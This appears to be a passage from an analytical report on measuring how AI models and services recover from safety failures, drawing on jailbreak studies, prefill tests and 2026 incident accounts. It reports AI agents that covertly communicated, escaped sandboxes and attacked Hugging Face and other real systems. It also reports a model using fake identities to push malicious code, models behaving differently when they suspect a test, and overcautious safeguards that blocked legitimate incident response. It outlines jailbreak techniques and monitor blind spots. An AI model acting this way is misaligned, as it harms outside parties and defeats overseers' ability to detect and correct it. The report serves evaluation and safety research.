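Zhang and colleagues applied this to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and to Qwen3-8B. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of harmful requests disguised as harmless or complicated ones, the share of safe answers rose from 48 to 91 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 49 to 95 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 56 to 95 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The models still answered at least 96 per cent of the harmless requests in a separate test of excessive refusal.

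The rise in safe answers combines resistance, in which a model never begins to reason unsafely, with recovery, in which it does but still reaches a safe answer. The recovery rate separates the two. Zhang and colleagues measured it on WildJailbreak and on Fortress, a set of expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. After Self-ReSET training, all three models recovered more often than the original models and than versions trained with two other reinforcement-learning methods, DAPO and RECAP. DAPO is the learning algorithm that Self-ReSET uses, but without the saved failures. RECAP has models practise on unsafe reasoning prepared in advance.

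However, each version had its own set of unsafe traces, and some sets may have been easier to recover from than others. A second test avoids this difference. Zhang and colleagues inserted unsafe reasoning of various lengths and had each version continue from it. The published percentages are consistent with all versions of a model sharing one set of traces, with 131, 123 and 106 traces for the three models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of safe answers after the first 50 tokens of a trace, followed by the percentage after the full trace.

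| Version | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 13.0 | 7.5 / 2.8 |
| DAPO | 31.3 / 11.5 | 52.8 / 22.0 | 56.6 / 40.6 |
| RECAP | 38.9 / 14.5 | 72.4 / 40.7 | 60.4 / 40.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 74.8 / 39.7 | 82.1 / 63.4 | 87.7 / 81.1 |

Models recovered less often from the full trace in every case, but the size of the drop varied widely. After Self-ReSET, the recovery rate from a full trace was almost as high as from its first 50 tokens for Qwen3-8B, but only about half as high for the 7-billion-parameter model. Evaluators therefore need to report how far the failure had gone along with the recovery rate.

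The original models may be at a disadvantage in this comparison. The number of traces in each set is close to the number of WildJailbreak requests that the original model answered unsafely, so the traces were probably its own failures, and a model will do badly on cases chosen because it failed them. The comparison between the three trained versions is fairer, and Self-ReSET still leads by a wide margin.

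Recovery rates also depend on how obvious the unsafe reasoning is. Zhang and colleagues tested the two distilled models on traces that introduce the harmful purpose gradually and make it seem less serious. The original models recovered from none of them. The versions trained with Self-ReSET recovered from 23.5 and 37 per cent of them, far less often than from ordinary traces.

The guard model that selects unsafe traces for the main recovery rate can also miss subtle ones. When Zhang and colleagues compared its labels with GPT-4o's on 2,935 fragments of reasoning, it missed 904 unsafe fragments, about 35 per cent of all the unsafe ones. If the missed fragments resemble the gradual ones, the published recovery rates are too high for unsafe reasoning in general.

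Recovery can look much easier with outside help. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, the best phrase to insert into a model's reasoning was "Wait, think safely". Phrases that only asked the model to think again, without mentioning safety, did not bring its reasoning back above the safety threshold. This suggests some models can reason safely when reminded to, but do not start doing so on their own.

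### Other tests that continue past the first failure

*Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a user who has jailbroken a model keeps asking questions. The researchers began with 320 harmful requests and used four automated attacks on 15 models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Sonnet. These models are now old, so the paper is mainly useful for its method.

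After each successful jailbreak, Yang and colleagues asked 11 follow-up questions about the same subject, such as which details mattered most in the second step of a plan. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 53 to 65 per cent of these questions, depending on the attack. Claude 3 Sonnet did so for 10 to 18 per cent, and Mistral 7B for 93 per cent after one of the attacks. The share of answers that were not harmful is an estimate of q under continuing pressure, at least for the first turn after a failure.

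They also asked about unrelated harmful subjects, this time whether or not the first attack had worked. Averaged over the models, between 20 and 29 per cent of these follow-ups succeeded. The first attack may not have caused these successes, since weakly protected models answer some harmful questions even in a new conversation. Its lasting effect would be the difference between the success rate after a jailbreak and the rate for the same questions asked on their own.

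In Jamil and Schmitt's more recent medical conversations, the chance of recovery depended heavily on the earlier responses. The third response was safe in 26 per cent of conversations where the first was safe and the second unsafe, but in only 9 per cent of those where the first two were both unsafe.

The same drop occurs within each of the eight models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovery fell from 63 to 24 per cent, and for Llama 4 Maverick from 9 to less than 1 per cent. One explanation is that unsafe text makes the next unsafe response more likely. Another is that some scenarios are hard for a model throughout, so they are overrepresented among conversations with two unsafe responses. In either case, a single q is too simple. An evaluator should at least report recovery from new failures separately from recovery after several unsafe turns, since an average over both depends on how many long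 failures the test includes.

### Why resistant systems are hard to score

A system's recovery rate covers only the conversations in which it failed. A resistant system may fail only under strong attacks, in which case its recovery rate is based on harder cases than a weaker system's.

Suppose two systems recover equally well, each from 80 per cent of the failures that weak attacks cause and 30 per cent of those that strong attacks cause. An evaluator tries 100 weak and 100 strong attacks on each. The first system resists all the weak attacks and fails under ten strong ones, so it recovers from three failures out of ten, or 30 per cent. The second fails under 80 attacks of each kind and recovers from 88 failures out of 160, or 55 per cent. The second appears much better at recovery only because it also fails under weak attacks.

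The comparison could also be biased the other way, because if a resistant system's few failures are mostly bad luck, its next response may well be fine. A resistant system also doesn't always score worse on recovery. Grok 4.3 failed in far fewer of the medical conversations than Gemini 2.5 Pro and still recovered much more often. If Grok failed mainly in the hardest scenarios, its real advantage in recovery is even larger. Comparing the two models only in scenarios where both failed would help test this.

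Recovery rates are also hard to estimate when failures are rare. If a system fails ten times and recovers seven times, its recovery rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. Narrowing that to about ten points either side would take roughly 80 failures. If the system fails once in 100 attempts, that requires about 8,000 attempts, and more as failures become rarer. Stronger attacks would produce failures faster but would also change which failures the evaluator is measuring.

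### Starting from the same failed transcript

One remedy is to give every system the same conversations, in which the assistant has already failed, and see what it does next. This is called prefilling because the evaluator writes part of the assistant's side in advance. Every system then starts from the same failures, and the evaluator can run as many trials as the budget allows, even on a system that almost never fails on its own.

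Anthropic uses this method with real conversations users have shared through its feedback button. In one test, newer Claude models continued conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled poorly. The results differ sharply from those of a single-message test.

| Model | Appropriate response to a single high-risk message | Appropriate continuation of an older model's conversation |
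|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 36% |

The three models are within two percentage points of each other on single messages, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 are 55 points apart when continuing conversations already under way. The continuation test doesn't measure recovery alone, because the older models had responded well in some of those conversations. Still, a test that started every conversation from scratch could easily miss a gap this large. Anthropic notes that the continuation test doesn't measure how likely a model is to respond well from the start.

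A good result for one kind of failure may not carry over to another. Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised disagreeing with users. Testers sometimes found this disagreement excessive. Anthropic did not limit the test to conversations in which the older model had been sycophantic, so some may have needed no correction.

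Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) fixed that problem by using only conversations in which earlier models had behaved sycophantically. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. But if many of the conversations record Opus 4.6's own failures, it was tested on the cases it handles worst, so the selection may favour newer models. The inserted reasoning traces may have put Zhang and colleagues' original models at a disadvantage for the same reason. A fairer set would include an equal number of failures from each system in the comparison.

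Prefilling also assumes that a model treats the inserted text as its own. Anthropic reasons that a model tries to stay consistent with what it has already said, which makes changing direction harder. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that this assumption sometimes fails. They inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences on trivial questions, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster video games. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether the text was its own, it disowned 9 to 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written.

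A model that recognises a failure as someone else's may find it easier to reject, so a prefilled test could overstate how well it recovers from its own failures. The risk seems greatest for serious misbehaviour. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of transcripts in which an AI agent had already taken harmful actions. Wang and colleagues could not check how often it would wrongly disown such behaviour of its own, because models rarely produce it themselves. In ordinary conversations, models that only had to continue the conversation almost never remarked that someone had replaced an earlier response.

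An insertion may affect a model even if the model doesn't mention it, and noticing the insertion seems partly separate from correcting it. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model recognised the text as foreign, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Evaluators can therefore reduce recognition by matching the model's style and removing stray formatting. In one set of transcripts, hidden tags left by the testing software helped Opus 4.5 identify text from another model. After recording recovery, evaluators can also ask the model whether it thinks it wrote the earlier responses, and break down the results by its answer.

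Not every provider lets outsiders write the assistant's side of a conversation, so Wang and colleagues could test only models that allowed it. For other models, an outside evaluator could paste the failed conversation into a user's message, but the model would then be commenting on a transcript instead of continuing the conversation.

Even a perfectly disguised transcript may put a system in a state it would never reach by itself. If a model almost never gives instructions for fraud, its behaviour after an inserted page of them is weak evidence of how it typically fails. The system's own failures, however few, are better evidence of how long failures will last in use. The shared transcript is better for comparing systems, provided the next user message is also the same for all of them. That message should continue the attack in some trials and contain a plain prohibited request in others,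 to measure recovery both during and after an attack.

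## Measuring recovery of the deployed service

A model can return to safe behaviour in one conversation while the same attack keeps working in other conversations. Recovery of the whole service depends mostly on how soon the operator's staff notice a failure, stop it and fix its cause. This recovery is measured in hours or days, using evidence from incident reports.

### Dating an incident

The times of five events in an incident are worth recording. Onset is the first harmful use or action. Detection is when someone able to act on the failure recognises it. Containment stops further use, repair removes the weakness, and verification tests whether the repair works.

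| Duration | From | To | What it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Onset | Detection | Monitoring and outside reports |
| Time to containment | Detection | Containment | Whether staff have the authority and tools to stop the failure |
| Time to repair | Detection | Repair | How hard the weakness is to remove |
| Time to verification | Repair | End of testing | Whether a realistic test exists |

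These definitions are a proposal, but they stay close to existing practice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the extreme case of AI systems operating outside anyone's control. It also separates containing the threat from removing it, because relaxing containment too early restores the original danger. It lists "verification" before the response, where it presumably means confirming that an incident is real.

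Time to repair is measured from detection because repair sometimes comes before containment. If an incident is still unrepaired when its report is published, its repair time is censored. Leaving such incidents out of an average would make operators look faster at repair than they are.

### Exposure

A rough measure of exposure is the number of successful uses per day times the number of days until containment. If a jailbreak works 200 times a day and the operator contains it after 12 days, the total is 2,400 successful uses. Improving resistance by halving the success rate would reduce that total to 1,200. Improving recovery by containing the jailbreak after 3 days, with the success rate unchanged, would reduce it to 600.

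The calculation can also show which part of the response was slow. If 10 of the 12 days passed before anyone noticed, there would still have been 2,000 successful uses even if containment had then been instant.

Both comparisons depend on assumptions that are often false. Halving the success rate halves the number of successful uses only if people don't try again. If each user makes up to five attempts, with a 40 per cent chance of success each time, 92 per cent of users eventually succeed. With a 20 per cent chance each time, 67 per cent do, so the number of successful users falls by about a quarter.

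The calculation also assumes a constant number of uses per day, but a jailbreak can spread. Suppose people use it 100 times a day for the first three days, and the daily number then doubles every three days. They use it 4,500 times over 12 days, but only 300 times in the first three. Containment within three days then prevents 93 per cent of the uses, compared with 75 per cent when use is constant. Early containment is therefore most valuable for a jailbreak that people are sharing.

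### GPT-4o: recovery by rollback

The simplest documented case had no attacker. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see a problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

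Detection took about three days from the start of the release. Partial containment followed the same day, and repair took about two days. The exposure is unknown. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but neither account gives how many used the update or what share of its responses were sycophantic.

Before the launch, expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Approval ratings are a poor way to detect flattery because users tend to give good ratings when they are flattered. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks helped cause the problem.

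A rollback restores the reference condition directly, so it can be fast and complete. But it works only if the earlier version lacked the fault, so it wouldn't help against a jailbreak that works on both versions. It also removes the update's improvements. The process that produced the fault remains, so the next update could bring it back. OpenAI was still adding sycophancy tests to its launch process when it published its account on 2 May.

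### Fable 5: access returned, but when was the repair?

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to date. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

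On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By these dates, Fable 5's outage lasted 19 days, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds down to two weeks.

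Those 19 days measure how long users went without the model. The repair was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready or when Amazon found the technique. The repair could have taken a few days, with the rest of the outage spent on negotiation, or it could have taken nearly the whole period. Using the date access returned as the repair date would therefore measure the government's decision as much as Anthropic's engineering.

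The time before the suspension is also uncertain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access". If so, the model stayed available for some time after Anthropic learned of the problem. Anthropic's account, published four days later, does not mention this. The model had been public for only three days when the suspension began, which limits the exposure in either case.

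The 99 per cent figure may also overstate how much the repair changed for users. When the classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in testing that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless that model's safeguards intervene, a user could get much the same help from it. Anthropic would presumably reply that this shows how little the jailbreak added.

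### How severe was the jailbreak?

Exposure counts every successful use equally, so it needs a measure of severity alongside it. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
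- Breadth is the number of different tasks or targets it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain and breadth mainly concern how much harm successful uses can do, while ease and discoverability help determine how many successful uses there will be. Assessors consider recovery time only at their discretion. They can raise the level if a jailbreak has no near-term fix, but they cannot use recovery time to lower it.

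A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Several weaker models could do what Fable 5 did, so the Amazon technique would probably score at or near 0, though the government evidently took it more seriously than that.

Severity can also fall without a repair. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been severe, because the example assumes no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Operators should therefore keep the original score and its date on record, so that a change in the outside world is not mistaken for recovery.

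CNAS proposes four similar criteria, including "depth", which Anthropic's scale lacks. Depth is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent. CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to agents.

CNAS would also give the assessment to two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk, which could mean anything from issuing a patch to ending public access. There is a good case for outside scoring, because a developer benefits from a low score that lets it keep selling the model. An agreed process might also have shortened the Fable 5 outage.

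### Hugging Face: two organisations, two timelines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Both companies had to recover, and their timelines differ.

According to the independent evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test runs began on 7 July, and on the evening of 8 July the agents set up a message board they were not supposed to have. They began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and activity wound down over the next two days. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The exact window of the intrusion at Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises a later Hugging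 Face report.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 9 July (first recorded action) or 11 July (main attack) | 12 May (first message between agents) or 26 May (first unintended internet access) |
| Detection | By 13 July, exact time not given | Late May (one team) or 19 July (security alert) |
| Containment | 13 July, by cutting network access | From 19 July, by stopping the test runs |
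| Repair | By 16 July for the entry routes | By 8 July for some routes, no date for the rest |
| Verification | No date in these accounts | No date in these accounts |

Hugging Face reached containment about four and a half days after the first recorded action. OpenAI's time to detection depends heavily on which events count as the start and as detection. The alert on 19 July came 8 days after the main attack began, but 68 days after the first message. One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders responsible for the security response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so 19 July is the better date for detection by someone able to act.

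The attack on Hugging Face ended six days before OpenAI's alert, so OpenAI's response can't have contained it. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked for help revoking stolen credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already revoked them. The agents didn't stop of their own accord either. Many of their runs ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off network access the next day. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own networks and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster, so the agents' behaviour had not recovered even though the attack on Hugging Face was over.

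OpenAI had also tried to repair its systems before the attack. The agents had been using Artifactory, a service they used to install software, as a message board, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. The security team blocked one known route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed testing. Its timeline lists the completed rebuild, the agents' new message board and their new way onto the internet under the same date, 8 July.

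The team had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it did not yet know that the agents were communicating. A test that repeated only the old exploit would have passed. A better one would have checked whether the agents could still communicate or reach the internet by any route.

### Repairs that miss the variants

The same caution applies to the new Fable 5 classifier. Its rate of over 99 per cent covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker can change the technique.

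Some methods change attacks automatically. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI developed in February 2026 to attack models whose internal workings the attacker can't see. A refusal normally doesn't show how close an attempt came to succeeding, so the method randomly distorts the harmful requests until some get through and uses the share that gets through as a score. An automated search then looks for added text that raises this score while gradually removing the distortion, until the undistorted requests also get through. An attacker could repeat the search against a patched classifier, so the value of the patch depends on how much harder it makes the next attack.

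An evaluator can measure how broadly a repair works by testing the original attack and a set of new variants before and after the repair. Suppose the original attack succeeded on 80 per cent of requests before the repair and 1 per cent afterwards, while the variants' success rate fell only from 60 to 45 per cent. An operator who published only the first result would seem to have solved the problem, but attackers who switched to a typical variant would still succeed more than half as often as they did with the original attack before the repair.

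The variants should be new each time, because developers can train against known ones. Someone other than the author of the repair should write them.

### Legitimate requests as a cost of repair

Blocking more variants usually means blocking more legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack has to get further before it reaches anything dangerous. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier that repaired the Amazon weakness then flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. Anthropic's announcement shows the benefit of the repair but gives no figure for this increase.

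According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the new version's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. Part of this improvement may reflect a policy change, because Fable 5.1 permits some searches for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 was designed to block. A service can thus regain its safety in June and some of its usefulness in September, which a single recovery date would not show.

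False refusals also continue for as long as the repair stays in place. If a patch blocks 2,000 legitimate requests a day, it will have blocked 180,000 after 90 days. That could be acceptable for stopping a critical jailbreak but not for stopping one that adds nothing to existing tools.

Sometimes these refusals slow another organisation's recovery. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, though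 it says this is not an argument against safeguards.

To measure how each repair affects legitimate use, an evaluator can run a fixed set of legitimate requests before and after it, including the kinds of work most likely to resemble an attack, such as debugging and incident response.

### Verification by replay

Another incident in July 2026 has a fuller record of what followed. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

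The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, an alert flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Time to detection was therefore about three days, and time to containment was about one hour. A faster response to the alert could have shortened the incident by an hour at most, whereas monitoring the runs as they happened could have shortened it by days. AISI is now introducing such monitoring.

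Three days is short compared with some cases. In a September assessment of its own test incidents, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The company found this in August, about seven months later, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

AISI could repair its own test environment with tighter network controls. To find out whether newer models would still misbehave, it used replay, which means recreating the circumstances of an incident and running models through them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in the simulated replays too. This check is essential because if Mythos 5 had behaved well in the replays, good behaviour by a newer model would have been no evidence of improvement.

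UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested.

The number of replays matters as well. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 original runs with Mythos 5, or 21 per cent. If a newer model had the same rate, the chance of 13 clean runs out of 13 would be under 5 per cent. Thirteen clean runs are therefore reasonable evidence of some improvement, but showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean runs.

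Evaluators can also start replays partway through an incident. The share of re-runs in which the model stops is a far better estimate of its recovery than its behaviour in the original incident. In one of Anthropic's own cases, an internal research model attacked outside systems but stopped as soon as it realised they were real, apparently recovering without help. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

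Monitoring can be tested the same way. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. If an operator had responded to that case by installing only the second set, the repair would not have caught the same behaviour.

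### When the model suspects a test

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports a large improvement in its latest model, Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026 along with the public version. The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also reports that the model was less likely to escape in controlled tests.

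Mythos 5.2 also appears to recognise tests more often than earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a separate set of behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected what it did, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

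If a model suspects a test in a fraction *a* of test runs, and misbehaves at rate *x* when it does and rate *y* when it doesn't, the measured rate is *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*. If the model rarely suspects a test in deployment, it will misbehave there at a rate close to *y*. If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, *x* is zero, and *y* is the measured rate divided by 1 − *a*.

With a measured rate of 3.1 per cent, y would be 5.4 per cent if the model suspected a test in 43 per cent of runs, but 31 per cent if it suspected one in 90 per cent. The more often a model suspects a test, the weaker its good behaviour in tests is as evidence of how it behaves in deployment.

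The same formula gives some reason to believe the improvement is real. Suppose Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and Mythos 5.2 behaves just as badly when it doesn't suspect one. Awareness alone could then explain the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in about 92 per cent of runs. That is far above 43 per cent, but that figure comes from different tests, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise. Part of the fall is probably real, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

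A model may also behave worse when it believes its targets are simulated, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In Anthropic's replay of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. If they believed this, the replay overstates how often they would attack real targets.

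Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems, which is a reason to be careful with that excuse. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the targets look more real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

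Replay is therefore better at showing that a repair failed than that it worked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of testing explains the newer models' behaviour. An evaluator could separate these explanations by running the same replay at several levels of realism and reporting both the attack rate and the share of runs in which the model suspected a test. If the attack rate stayed low as suspicion fell, training would be the better explanation.

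### Releases that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on machines it controlled. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator who pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, and companies that host the model can switch to it, but the old copies keep working.

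The exposure calculation then has no containment date. Suppose a flaw in an open-weight model causes 200 harmful uses a day, and the number halves every 180 days as people move to the corrected version. The total eventually reaches about 52,000, compared with 2,400 for the hosted service that took 12 days to contain its jailbreak. The assumed rate of decline is optimistic for deliberate misuse, because attackers have a reason to keep the flawed version, unlike ordinary users who want to replace a model that flatters them or makes mistakes.

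The lack of central control also has benefits, such as letting Hugging Face use GLM-5.2 in its investigation without a provider controlling its staff's access to the model. But a developer that releases weights should report containment of misuse as impossible, instead of leaving the entry blank or counting the release of a corrected version as containment. Most of the protection then has to come from making the model resistant before release and from defending likely targets. CNAS recommends that governments help secure the systems a jailbroken model might be used to attack. This defence would work just as well against a model that nobody can recall.

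## Estimating basin size

Basin size is the share of disturbed states from which a system recovers without outside help. It is hard to measure for AI, partly because AI systems may not have a second lasting state to settle into.

### The chance of returning

Researchers who study power grids and other complex systems estimate basin size with a measure called basin stability, which dates from 2013. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, write it as an integral:

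S = ∫ χ(x) ρ(x) dx

Here x is a disturbed state, and ρ(x) describes how likely the disturbance is to produce it. The function χ(x) is 1 if the system returns from x and 0 if it doesn't. S is therefore the probability that the system returns after a disturbance drawn from ρ. Researchers estimate S by drawing N disturbed states at random, letting the system run from each, and calculating M/N, where M is the number of runs that return.

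No published estimate of this kind appears to exist for a deployed AI system, so the following example is invented. An evaluator takes 500 conversations in which the model has given unsafe responses, then continues each with ordinary messages and an occasional plain request for something prohibited. A conversation counts as returned if the model starts refusing these requests within 20 turns and keeps refusing them. If 430 conversations return, the estimated basin stability is 0.86. The standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14/500), or about 0.016, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.89.

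That standard error assumes 500 separate conversations. If the evaluator ran 50 conversations ten times each, and the outcome depended entirely on the conversation, the standard error would be 0.049. If the same conversation returns on some runs but not others, M/N estimates the average chance of return.

The estimate also depends on which disturbances the evaluator includes. Suppose 400 of the 500 conversations contained one mildly unsafe response and 95 per cent of them returned, while the other 100 contained a long run of serious ones and half returned. The total number that returned is still 430. For the same model, the estimate would be 0.73 with equal numbers of mild and serious cases, and 0.94 with 98 per cent mild cases. An evaluator should therefore publish the distribution of disturbances along with the estimate, and ideally the return rate for each kind, so that readers can apply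 their own weights.

The estimate also depends on how long each test runs. Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the first exit from the basin*, define finite-time basin stability as the chance of returning within a stated time. If 300 of the 500 conversations returned within five turns, 400 within ten and 430 within 20, the estimates would be 0.60, 0.80 and 0.86. Only the level at which the estimates stop rising measures the basin's size. A short limit counts slow returns as failures, and returns are slowest near the edge of a basin.

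In the two-state model of safe and unsafe responses, the curve keeps rising toward 1. A system with a 0.08 chance of recovering per turn returns within 20 turns in 81 per cent of cases and within 50 turns in 98 per cent. Reporting 0.81 as its basin size would only restate the recovery rate less clearly. Basin size adds information only if the system never returns from some states, or takes far longer to return from them.

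Schultz and colleagues also consider repeated disturbances. If the system has time to settle between them, its chance of surviving n disturbances is about Sⁿ, so a system with a basin stability of 0.86 has a 47 per cent chance of surviving five. If they come too quickly, even a system with a basin stability of 1 can fail. In one simulation, a pendulum could recover from any one push, but the pushes came so often that they added up and eventually drove it out of its basin. A user who renews an attack before the model has recovered might have the same effect.

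### The weakest direction

An average over random disturbances is a reasonable guide to accidents, but attackers don't choose at random. Klinshov and colleagues therefore propose measuring the smallest disturbance that can push a system out of its basin, which is the system's tolerance in its weakest direction. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) calls a very similar quantity the "minimal critical shock".

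The smallest disturbance that can destabilise a system may not be in the direction where random disturbances destabilise it most often. Klinshov and colleagues studied a pendulum under a constant force. Once the force passed a certain level, the smallest push that could destabilise the pendulum was backward, but the pendulum returned from random backward pushes more often than from random forward ones. An engineer who looked only at these averages would have guarded against forward pushes and left the pendulum exposed to the smallest destabilising one.

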